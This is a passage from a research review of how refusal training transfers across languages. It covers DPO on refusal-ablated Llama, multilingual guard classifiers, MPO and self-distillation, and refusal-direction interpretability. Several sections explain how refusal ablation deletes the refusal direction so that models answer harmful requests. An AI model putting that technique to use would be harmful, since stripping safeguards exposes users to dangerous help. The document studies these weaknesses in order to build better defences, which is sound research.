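2. Two guard models, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, classify the questions. Only those that both label unsafe remain.
3. Llama 3.1 70B writes a refusal, which becomes the preferred answer. A version of the same model without its refusals writes the rejected answer.
4. The guard models check the answers. Both must label the refusal safe, and at least one must label the rejected answer unsafe.

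Each language has 2,889 training triples and 1,400 test requests (100 per category). The model wrote the questions separately in each language, so a small difference between Polish and English results may come from differences in the questions.

A researcher reviewed 100 triples per language in machine translation and found that all 1,200 preferred answers were safe refusals. The researcher judged 93 of the 100 rejected answers dangerous in English, but only 63 in French, 63 in Latvian and 57 in German. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers, which DPO uses for training, was therefore clearer in some languages than in others.

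Krasnodębska and colleagues trained refusal-ablated models, whose learned refusals had already been removed. The usual method is to find the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and delete it from the model's computation. This makes the model much less likely to refuse. The ablated version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 74.7% of the English requests, and to 59.4% on average across the 12 languages.

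Krasnodębska and colleagues then applied DPO to copies of this model. They trained one copy on only the 2,889 English triples, another on a balanced set of 34,668 triples in all 12 languages, and eleven more on one of the other languages each. The two guard models that had filtered the data also graded the answers, which is the same weakness as in MSafeTemp. GPT-4o-mini decided the cases where the guard models disagreed.

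### What each training language achieved

The table shows the ASR for six of the training languages. The last column averages the results over all 12 test languages.

| Training language | English | German | French | Polish | Lithuanian | Latvian | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ablated model) | 74.71% | 26.18% | 49.71% | 78.96% | 41.93% | 53.89% | 59.4% |
| English | 0.94% | 1.67% | 4.29% | 2.04% | 3.41% | 6.16% | 2.5% |
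| French | 1.14% | 3.46% | 1.14% | 2.26% | 6.09% | 7.30% | 3.5% |
| German | 3.93% | 1.21% | 5.50% | 2.89% | 15.11% | 16.32% | 5.8% |
| Polish | 12.00% | 6.54% | 6.29% | 3.43% | 14.71% | 19.64% | 8.1% |
| Lithuanian | 26.57% | 14.71% | 8.79% | 20.32% | 4.96% | 13.79% | 15.1% |
| Latvian | 35.00% | 11.34% | 12.29% | 33.00% | 18.04% | 8.07% | 20.8% |

Training on English labels reduced the attack success rate to 0.94% in English and to 6.16% in Latvian, where it worked least well. Transfer was about 0.90 to Latvian and about 0.97 across the 11 non-English languages. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, transfer was at most 0.11 after fine-tuning on English examples.

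Training on Latvian labels left an attack success rate (ASR) of 35% in English. Transfer from Latvian to English was about 0.63, so even the weakest training language in the matrix transferred considerably. Latvian was weak partly because training on its labels left an ASR of 8.07% in Latvian itself.

With the same number of triples, English labels gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than a language's own labels in Latvian, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian. Own-language labels did better only in German, French, Czech and Slovenian. The quality of the rejected answers does not explain the pattern well. French and Latvian had equally few dangerous rejected answers in the manual check, yet French was the second-best training language by average ASR and Latvian was the worst.

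Refusal training in English also reduced toxic output. On RTP-LX, the set of provocative prompts that Li and colleagues had used, the average ASR over the 12 languages fell from 18.1% to 1.0%. DPO on an ablated Llama therefore improved refusal and reduced toxicity across languages. This weakens the idea that refusal is harder to transfer than toxicity reduction, and makes the training method and the starting model more likely explanations for the earlier contrast.

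### Refusing in another language

Language consistency is the share of a model's answers that are in the language of the request. English-only training reduced it sharply in some languages.

| Language | ASR, English labels | ASR, balanced set | Consistency before | Consistency, English labels | Consistency, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
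| French | 4.3% | 1.3% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 22.3% |
| German | 1.7% | 0.7% | 88.1% | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Czech | 2.4% | 3.2% | 82.1% | 40.8% | 82.4% |
| Slovak | 3.6% | 9.2% | 73.8% | 23.4% | 62.5% |
| Latvian | 6.2% | 8.9% | 82.4% | 53.2% | 65.7% |
| Mean of 12 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 91% | 68% | 69% |

After English training, at least 73% of the answers to Slovak requests were safe but not in Slovak, and most of these were probably in English. This counts as transfer because the user does not get harmful help. But a Slovak speaker who gets an English refusal may not understand why the model won't answer or where else to look for help. The released model GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of at most 2% on the same test, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence.

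Switching out of the language of the request may have made some answers safer. After training on Italian labels, the model answered 78.6% of Slovak requests in Slovak and had an ASR of 25.3%, compared with 3.6% after training on English labels. But after training on Latvian labels, it answered only 16.0% of Slovak requests in Slovak and still had an ASR of 18.4%. For Spanish requests, training on English labels nearly eliminated harmful answers even though almost every answer remained in Spanish, so a change of language cannot explain the transfer there.

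Labels in more languages did not reliably keep the model in the user's language either. The balanced set reduced average consistency about as much as the English set did, and it did far worse than the English set in French. After training on German alone, only 17.0% of the model's answers to German requests were in German, although every refusal in the training data was in German.

### Whether English labels were insufficient

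Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English does not ensure safety in other languages. They also write that the balanced set gave the lowest ASR for both model sizes, but in their results for the 8B model it had the highest average ASR of the four training mixes they compared, at 3.52%, against 2.52% for the English-only set. The English-only set did better in seven of the 12 languages, including Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak, with a twelfth of the training data. The recovered share for the 11 languages other than English was about 1.02.

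The one-point difference for the 8B model is too small to show that English labels are better, because there is only one result per mix and no measure of variation between runs. But it doesn't support the claim that English labels were insufficient for this model. That claim fits the 70B model better, where the result was 5.12% with English labels and 0.47% with the balanced set. For the 8B model, the best argument against English-only training is the number of answers in the wrong language, but the balanced set had the same problem.

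Over-refusal is a particular concern because every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on matched harmless requests, although doing so is practical. Neuwinger and colleagues, for instance, found that their multilingual training reduced the open model Apertus's refusal rate on harmless English requests from 20.8% to 6.2%.

RefusEU's nearest substitute for a test of whether the model refuses harmless requests is a set of 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence. A judge model rated the correctness of the 8B model's answers from 1 to 5. After English-only training, the average was 3.95 in high-resource languages, so the model was still doing most of those tasks. In low-resource languages, the average fell from 2.05 to 1.14. The drop could reflect refusals, answers in the wrong language or poor ability. It could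 also be a reporting error, because the published fluency and correctness scores for the ablated model are identical in all six low-resource languages, which is unlikely for two separate ratings. Scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed, but a model can choose the right option and still refuse an open-ended question.

### New learning or reactivation

Meta had trained the ablated Llama to refuse harmful requests before its refusals were removed. The model may have kept much of what it had learned, such as how to recognise a harmful request in Spanish and how to phrase a Spanish refusal. Training on English labels may then have reconnected these existing abilities. If so, the experiment measures how easily English labels reactivate multilingual safety training, and is much weaker evidence about whether they could replace it.

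This explanation is an inference, since Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test it. They present ablation as a way to see training more clearly once a model's safety mechanisms are gone, but there are good reasons to take the explanation seriously. Yong and colleagues cite Meta's report on Llama 3 as an example of multilingual safety training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that models trained for safety share a refusal direction across languages. If English training restored that direction or built a substitute for it, refusals could return in many languages at once. The ablation's effects were also incomplete, or at least uneven, since the ablated 8B model answered only 26% of the German requests harmfully.

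The result from Shen and colleagues fits the same explanation. Their plain Llama 2 had no earlier safety training to reactivate, and English labels hardly helped it in other languages. But the model was also older and weaker, and it was trained with a different method and different data, so any of these differences could explain the weak transfer.

Some of the results are hard to explain by reactivation alone. Before its refusals were removed, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 34.6% in Latvian and 15.4% in Lithuanian. English training brought the ablated model down to 6.2% and 3.4%, so it must have done more than restore the original refusals, though without harmless controls the added effect could be a general reluctance to answer. Li and colleagues' results also show that transfer does not require earlier safety training, since mGPT had none and its toxicity still fell across languages.

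A more decisive experiment would train a model on the RefusEU triples that can already follow instructions in all 12 languages but has never had safety training. If transfer remained near 0.97, reactivation would not be needed to explain it. If transfer fell towards the 0.11 that Shen and colleagues' results imply, most of the apparent success of English labels would have depended on earlier safety training. The model's developers would have to document its earlier training data thoroughly. Even the history of the ablated 8B model is uncertain, since Krasnodębska and colleagues link to a version called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a name that suggests its makers changed more than its refusals.

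## How many languages need safety labels

Safety labels can cover English alone, every language, or some number in between. In the RefusEU experiment, spreading the labels over 12 European languages did not make the 8B model safer than using only English labels. Apart from training that targets particular neurons, researchers have four main methods for extending safety behavior to many more languages, and these methods need very different amounts of non-English data.

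| Remedy | Signal | Training or use | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate labels into many languages | Refusals and helpful answers in each language | Fine-tune the chat model on all of them | The translations keep the harm, and the answers are sound in every language |
| Label a few representative languages | "Safe" and "unsafe" labels in those languages | Train a classifier and apply it to other languages too | Languages with similar internal representations can share one boundary between safe and unsafe |
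| Match the model's English behavior | The model's own reaction to the same request in English | Adjust the model until it reacts similarly in the other language | The English behavior is safe and suits the other language |
| Translate before checking | English safety labels | Translate each request into English, then classify it | The translation keeps whatever made the request harmful |

### Labels in 44 languages

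Neuwinger and colleagues used the MSafeTemp pipeline to expand 2,000 English requests into 44 languages and trained open models on the result in two stages. The supervised stage used about 208,000 refusals of harmful requests, 201,000 answers to harmless ones and 1.85 million examples of general instruction-following. They trained the Llama and Olmo models on a smaller sample with the same proportions.

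For the DPO stage, each model answered the training requests several times, and a judge model labelled the answers. Each preference pair ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, or a helpful answer above an unnecessary refusal. By then, Apertus answered harmful requests so rarely that only 5,088 of its 58,272 pairs involved them, and the rest trained it to answer harmless requests.

The test used translated HarmBench requests in 43 of the training languages (all except English) and in 16 languages with no training data.

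| Model | ASR, trained languages | ASR, untrained languages | Ratio of relative reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 0.89 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 0.99 |

The last column is the transfer ratio with the trained languages in place of English. After training, the untrained languages were at most 1.2 points worse, which is good evidence that a language doesn't need its own labels when 44 others have them. Neuwinger and colleagues report no model trained on the English part alone, so we can't calculate the recovered share or determine whether English labels would have been enough.

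When retested on MultiJail, a public RefusEU version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0% over nine languages, although only Italian is in RefusEU. This is limited evidence of transfer from a much smaller set of languages, because the original Llama's ASR was already only 3.3% on this test and the retrained model may simply refuse more requests of every kind.

### A general rule or nearby languages

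Many of the 16 untrained languages have a close relative among the trained ones. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, for instance, and Galician to Portuguese. If the models had only learned to refuse in languages that resemble the training data, these should have ended up safer than Basque, which has no known relatives. Grouping the per-language results by family gives a rough check:

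| Untrained languages | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a close relative in training | 10.3% → 1.4% | 18.3% → 3.3% | 16.3% → 1.7% |
| Armenian, Basque, Georgian, Irish, Welsh | 11.9% → 1.4% | 8.3% → 2.9% | 14.8% → 1.7% |
| Hausa | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

All three models ended up as safe in the five languages with no close relative among the trained languages as in the nine with one. Closeness to a trained language is therefore a poor explanation for most of the improvement. A better explanation is that the models learned a more general rule about harm, though they may have needed 44 varied languages to learn it.

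Hausa and Zulu are the exceptions, and they account for most of Apertus's gap between trained and untrained languages. Training Apertus on labels in Swahili, a distant relative of Zulu, helped little in Zulu. With labels in Amharic and Yoruba, its ASR fell from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic and from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba. So a few low-resource languages may well need their own labels even when most don't.

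However, training on safety labels in a language did not guarantee a good result in that language. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Apertus's over-refusal rate in Yoruba rose from 0% to 27.3%, so part of its improvement there may be reluctance to answer.

All three models had already been through safety training, so, as in the RefusEU experiment, the new labels may have reactivated refusal rather than taught it. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained the pretrained version of Apertus, which had no earlier safety training. Its average ASR across all 60 test languages fell from 14.2% to 1.5%. Even if the final rate was zero in every trained language, the average for the untrained ones can't have been above 6%. The starting figure is uncertain because the pretrained model gave few gradable answers in some languages, but this is still better evidence of new learning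 than any result from an ablated model.

### What the added labels cost

The supervised stage made three of the four models below refuse more harmless requests, and DPO then reversed much of the increase. The mathematics scores come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in English.

| Model | Over-refusal: before, supervised, DPO | Mathematics: before, supervised, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% | 63.3%, 50.3%, 51.4% |
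| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 23.2%, 13.5%, 6.0% | 80.2%, 72.8%, 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% | 83.0%, 75.6%, 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% | 84.0%, 67.9%, 68.5% |

Over-refusal increased most in Olmo. Its ASR fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but it ended up refusing about one in five harmless requests. A second judge's ratings suggest that most of the over-refusal after the supervised stage consisted of partial or hedged answers rather than flat refusals. These are less annoying to users than flat refusals, but still worse than direct answers.

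The loss in mathematics is larger and DPO barely reduced it, but the safety labels are probably not the main cause. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained the pretrained Apertus-v1.5 on the safety data alone, its mathematics score went from 67.6% to 66.8%. Adding the general instruction data lowered it to 58.0%. The pretrained Olmo gained five points from the safety data alone. They suspect the quality of the general data caused the loss, and these comparisons support that explanation.

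Over-refusal depends heavily on whether the training data include harmless requests. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion, a Llama 3 variant for Southeast Asia, on Singlish prompts. They compared DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, with KTO, which needs only a good or bad label on each answer. Their harmless prompts had one answer each, so DPO could not use them.

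| Training | Harmless prompts included | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2% |
| Supervised | Yes | 1.2% |
| DPO | No | 69.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | Only in the supervised stage | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO | Yes | 1.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO on unsafe prompts | Only in the supervised stage | 30.6% |

KTO did no better than DPO once the harmless prompts were removed. A developer who adds refusals in a new language therefore needs harmless examples in that language too, which roughly doubles the work.

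### Thirteen languages chosen to cover 100

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and put a classifier in front of it, but classifiers have language gaps too. According to *SingGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught only 58% of the unsafe requests in one multilingual test and 29% in another, though about 95% of its warnings were correct in both. *MrGuard* (2025) reports that training a classifier only on English data made it generalize worse to other languages.

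Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages with labels in 13. They started from XLM-R, a model that turns text in 100 languages into vectors, and built the classifier in four steps:

1. They translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's vectors for each language, so that every language became a single point.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted the points into eight groups.
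3. They picked one or two languages with plenty of text from each group, such as Hindi and Tamil from the Indic one.
4. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe.

Bansal and Mishra do not explain their choice of eight groups well. They say that eight gave the maximal "inertia", the total squared distance of the points from the centres of their groups. But inertia normally shrinks as groups are added, so its maximum would be at one group.

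The larger version of the classifier averaged an F1 score of 86.3 in English. In 11 low-resource languages without training data, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese). The figure of 100 languages comes from XLM-R's coverage, and Bansal and Mishra report separate scores for far fewer.

The smaller experiments are more informative about how many languages need labels. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier scored 86.1 and the Sindhi-trained one 85.6. The choice of source language mattered more, since training on Hindi gave an average of 85.6 over 15 Indic languages and training on Sindhi gave 78.0.

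Belonging to the same cluster helped less than the design assumes.

| Training language | F1, six Indic languages | F1, six East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

A classifier trained on the "wrong" cluster lost 3.6 points in one direction and less than one in the other, so most of what it learned was evidently not specific to a cluster. Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 picked at random or with English alone, so the clusters themselves may add little. The training data and most of the tests are also machine-translated, which probably makes the untrained languages look easier than they are.

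### Matching the model's English behavior

A model that already refuses well in English can serve as its own standard. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measure how strongly a model prefers a safe answer w to an unsafe answer l, for the same request x:

gap = log P(w|x) / |w| − log P(l|x) / |l|

Here |w| and |l| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, the pieces into which a model cuts text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese and 0.04 in Bengali. Across languages, a smaller gap generally went with a higher ASR. MPO trains the model to reduce this quantity:

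loss = (β·gap in the target language − gap in English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The English gap is computed from a frozen copy of the model, so it stays fixed. With β = 1, training widens the Bengali gap from 0.04 towards 1.58 and narrows it if it goes past 1.58, whereas DPO has no such stopping point. The last term keeps the English behavior from drifting. In it, h is the model's internal state at the end of an English request, and h₀ is the same state in the frozen copy.

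MPO still needs pairs of safe and unsafe answers in every target language, but only a small number. Zhao and colleagues machine-translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages, making 700 pairs including the originals. On MultiJail, MPO lowered the average ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% after DPO on the same pairs. In Swahili, the ASR fell from 37.8% to 10.8% with MPO but barely fell with DPO. After MPO, scores on math problems stayed at 88.0% in English and rose from 40.1% to 44.7% in the other languages.

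These ASRs are not comparable with most others, because Zhao and colleagues count every answer except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack. When Neuwinger and colleagues retested a public MPO model with a different judge, its average ASR outside English was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. Much of the published improvement may therefore consist of confused or evasive answers that became clear refusals, which is useful to the person asking but does not reduce harmful help.

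Qin and colleagues removed the written answers altogether in their multilingual self-distillation (May 2026). Two copies of one model look at the same harmful request. The "student" sees it only in, say, Bengali. The "teacher" also sees the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then moves the student's prediction of each next token towards the teacher's:

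loss = average over tokens of weight × Σ S(v)·log[ S(v) / T(v) ]

S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two models agree. The weight is the teacher's certainty multiplied by one minus the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token, then rescaled to average 1 over the answer. If the certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight before rescaling is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is only 0.045. This concentrates training on the few tokens that determine whether the answer refuses or helps. Training changes only the student, but the answers it uses can come from either model.

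Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with answers sampled from the student. Swahili and Javanese were not in the training data.

| Training | MultiJail, ten languages | Swahili | Javanese | Multilingual mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 69.5% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Supervised | 8.5% | 50.8% | 6.4% | 20.8% |
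| DPO | 8.4% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 53.1% |
| MPO | 11.8% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 54.3% |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 58.1% |

The first three columns again count invalid answers as failures. This matters most for Qwen-3-8B in Swahili, where the failure rate fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% when the teacher supplied the training answers. Of the remaining failures, 57.1 points were invalid answers and 6.7 were unsafe ones, because self-distillation could not teach Qwen the Swahili it lacked.

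In another experiment, Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and instruction. Llama's failure rate on MultiJail was 11.6%, and its score on a multilingual knowledge test dropped from 48.2% to 18.6%. At least with this method, training on the model's own English behavior worked better than training on written refusals. For Qwen, Chinese worked almost as well as English as the source language, with a failure rate of 10.7% compared with 9.9% for English.

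Self-distillation needs good translations of the requests and a model that is already safe in the source language. If the model's English refusals are weak or excessive, the student would learn the same faults. The knowledge and mathematics tests would not reveal over-refusal.

### Translating the request before the check

A safety classifier needs only English labels if other languages are translated into English first. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that uses a detector to identify the language of a request. English text goes straight to the safety classifier, while other text goes through a translation model first. If a request mixes several languages, the system translates it part by part. The classifier then writes out its reasoning and gives a label, with a category of harm if the text is unsafe.

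Translation errors and classifier errors compound. If translation preserves the harm in 90% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 86% of harmful requests. Translation is likely to be worst in the languages where the chat model's own refusals are weakest. A single wrong phrase can hide the harm, as happened in some of the MultiJail translations. The chat model reads the original text, so it may understand a request that the classifier received only in garbled form.

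### Harms that the English data leave out

All four remedies start mainly from harms described in English. MSafeTemp goes furthest beyond this with its localized requests. On these, Apertus's ASR fell from 10.5% to 0.1% in the trained languages and from 13.7% to 0.1% in the untrained ones. But the training data contained about 39,000 localized requests from the same pipeline, and every test request keeps the pattern of an English original, so the models learned to refuse familiar harms even when the names were new. A harm with no English counterpart, such as the misreadings of Pancasila in IndoSafety, would be a harder test.

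CREST's results on text with region-specific safety labels are less encouraging. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, one such set, the smaller classifier had an F1 score of 69.4 and the larger one only 56.8, although the larger one was better in every language on the translated tests. The larger classifier still scored 81.8 on native data in Indic languages, so the weakness is not uniform. Matching a model to its English behavior has a more basic limit, because a model that doesn't recognise a local slur in an English request has no safe reaction to copy.

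Singlish is close to English, the language of the labels, but this closeness did not guarantee that Llama 3 8B would refuse local abuse. The model refused only 15.6% of the unsafe Singlish prompts and gave toxic answers to 47.0%. Lim and colleagues did not test the same prompts in standard English, so we can't say how much of this is due to the language.

Training on native material made a large difference. Lim and colleagues put texts from a Singaporean forum and local subreddits into prompts, and had GPT-4o write refusals using a list of harmful Singlish terms. After supervised training and KTO on 25,000 examples, SEA-Lion refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, up from 9.3%. Its rate of toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, although the abstract gives 99%. The two final rates add up to more than 100%, so the toxicity detector must have flagged many refusals, perhaps because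 they repeated an offensive word. These labels also go out of date because Singlish speakers online keep coining new terms.

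## Why refusals carry over or fail to inside the model

In experiments with English-only labels, transfer has ranged from almost none to nearly complete. To find out why, some researchers measure what happens inside a model as it reads a harmful request. If harmful requests in Thai and English set off the same internal process, training on English labels should also help in Thai. If they don't, the measurements may show where the process fails in Thai.

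### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activation. The refusal direction is a difference between two average activations:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Researchers take both averages at the same layer and the same position, usually near the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Here is an invented model that reads requests in three languages:

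| | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Difference | Position of harmful mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 2) | (5, 5) | (4, 3) | 7 |
| Language A | (1, 2) | (2.6, 3.2) | (1.6, 1.2) | 4 |
| Language B | (1, 2) | (−2, 6) | (−3, 4) | 2 |

The English refusal direction is (4, 3), which has length 5, so an activation (a, b) has position (4a + 3b) / 5 along it. On this scale, harmless requests average 2 in every language. If the model refuses whenever the position is above 5, it refuses the average harmful request only in English.

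In language A, harmful requests differ from harmless ones in the same direction as in English, but only 40% as much. In language B, the difference is as large as in English but at a right angle to it, so it doesn't change the position along the English direction. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two directions, is 1 if they are the same (language A), 0 if they are at right angles (language B) and −1 if they are opposite.

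Arditi and co-workers (2024) found that erasing this refusal direction led many open chat models to answer harmful requests, and that adding it could make them refuse harmless ones. Their work, summarised in *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), made the direction well known. Later work by Wollschläger and co-workers, cited in *Minionese*, found that refusal depends on several related directions, so a single one is an approximation.

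### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that languages "share" a refusal mechanism can mean three different things.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A shared direction exists | Changing activations along a direction from one language changes refusals in another | Causal |
| Requests in a language activate it | Harmful requests in that language lie further along the direction than harmless ones | Correlational |
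| Activation produces a refusal | Moving a request further along the direction makes the model refuse it | Causal |

A model can share a direction across languages even if Hausa requests rarely activate it. Requests can also activate the direction too weakly to produce a refusal, as in language A. In the Stanford analysis, a single tendency described models' MultiJail answers, but it comes from the answers alone, so it does not settle any of these claims.

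### Directions taken from four languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They calculated each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, after discarding harmful ones that the model was not inclined to refuse. They then suppressed the English direction while models read 572 other harmful requests in each language. If that direction mattered only in English, the models would still have refused requests in German or Thai.

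Suppressing the English refusal direction substantially increased harmful answers in all the languages. Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect. In three models, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, the share of harmful requests answered approached or exceeded 90% in every language that the models had previously handled safely. Adding a direction reduced harmful answers, and adding the English one lowered Gemma-2-9B's share to 0% in most languages. The directions were also roughly parallel across languages, most clearly around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

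These interventions are good causal evidence that a shared direction exists and that activating it produces refusals. But Wang and colleagues claim only that the direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably, so their result mainly describes cases where refusal works. The models had also had safety training, possibly with labels in several languages, so English labels alone may not have created the direction.

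The models were far less safe in Yoruba. Suppressing the English refusal direction raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so its refusals there depended on the direction too. Adding the direction instead lowered the rate only to 28%. Gemma may not have recognised more harm when it refused more often, because adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

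### How well models separate harmful from harmless requests

Wang and colleagues explain the remaining failures by poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measure it with the silhouette score. For each request, the score compares the average distance to requests of its own kind (a) with the average distance to the other kind (b):

score = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap. The table shows the average scores next to the share of harmful requests each model answered before any intervention.

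| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, answered | Llama-3.1-8B, separation | Gemma-2-9B, answered | Gemma-2-9B, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the best separation between harmful and harmless requests and the fewest harmful answers in both models, which fits the explanation. Yoruba fits it only in Gemma. Llama separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, but it answered over 20 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the separation score even if that group is close to the harmless one. If so, the score doesn't reliably show which languages are at risk.

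The link between separation and refusal is also only correlational, since nobody increased the separation to see whether refusals followed. In another experiment, they shifted the activations of harmful requests that a model had answered away from the average for answered requests and towards the average for refused ones. The model then refused nearly all of them. The position of a request's activations therefore affects whether the model refuses it, but this does not explain why some harmful requests start in a position where the model answers them.

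### Weak links in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated requests from the English test set Do-Not-Answer and had native speakers correct the translations and write localized versions. They then calculated the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations in each language and compared it with the English refusal direction. The retained share is the part of the English direction that this difference recovers:

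retained share = (r_language · r_English) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In the invented example, the retained share is 40% for language A and 0% for language B. These are the results at layer 16 for the translated requests in three models with 7–8 billion parameters:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
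| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the English direction. A negative value means that harmful requests were slightly behind harmless ones along the English direction. Localized requests gave similar results, so cultural content does not explain the weak connection to the English direction.

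The retained share equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the length, relative to English, of the difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests. Dividing the published retained shares by the published cosine similarities shows that the differences were 28–60% as long as the English one. The models therefore represented harmful and harmless requests differently in these languages, but mostly along directions other than the English one, as in language B. In Hausa, for example, the cosine similarity was between −0.03 and 0.03.

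Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they measured activations without changing them. They also warn that their Amharic measurements may be distorted because the models split Amharic words into so many fragments.

The behavioral check gives the geometry only limited support. On average, the models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of about 1%, which is hard to interpret without the same figure for English requests. The probability was 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, even though Hausa had almost no link to the English direction and Swahili had the strongest single link. These figures are averages over models, and they miss refusals in unexpected wording or in another language. Still, they give little reason to treat the retained share as a measure of how often a model refuses.

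### Whether both results can hold

Weak activation of a shared direction would explain a low retained share. It would not by itself explain a cosine similarity near zero, because it shortens the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests without changing its direction, as in language A. But these requests also differ in topic and wording, which also affects the averages.

A refusal direction that English and Twi share, but that few harmful Twi requests activate, could produce results close to those Oppong and colleagues found for Twi in Mistral, where the retained share was 3.7% and the cosine similarity was 0.08. If one in twenty harmful Twi requests moved the full English distance along the refusal direction and the others did not move along it at all, the retained share would be 5%. If differences in topic and wording also added a component half as long as the English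 direction and at a right angle to it, the cosine similarity would be about 0.10. The negative values need a further explanation, such as a difference in topic that happens to point away from refusal.

The results also depend on which requests were used. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, so their directions represent cases where refusal occurs. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so their averages would include requests that the model did not refuse. Both results can be correct if models use the same direction whenever they refuse, but requests in Hausa or Twi seldom activate it.

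The Yoruba results support this, since changing the English direction changed refusals there even though the model answered most harmful requests. However, adding the direction worked less well in Yoruba than elsewhere, so weak activation may not be the whole problem. The most direct test would be to strengthen the English direction while a model processes harmful and harmless requests in Twi, Hausa and Amharic. If the model began to refuse the harmful ones, weak activation would be a much better explanation than a separate refusal mechanism. Until someone runs that test, the evidence does not support Oppong and colleagues' claim that their results refute a universal representation of harm.

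### Harm that a model represents but does not refuse

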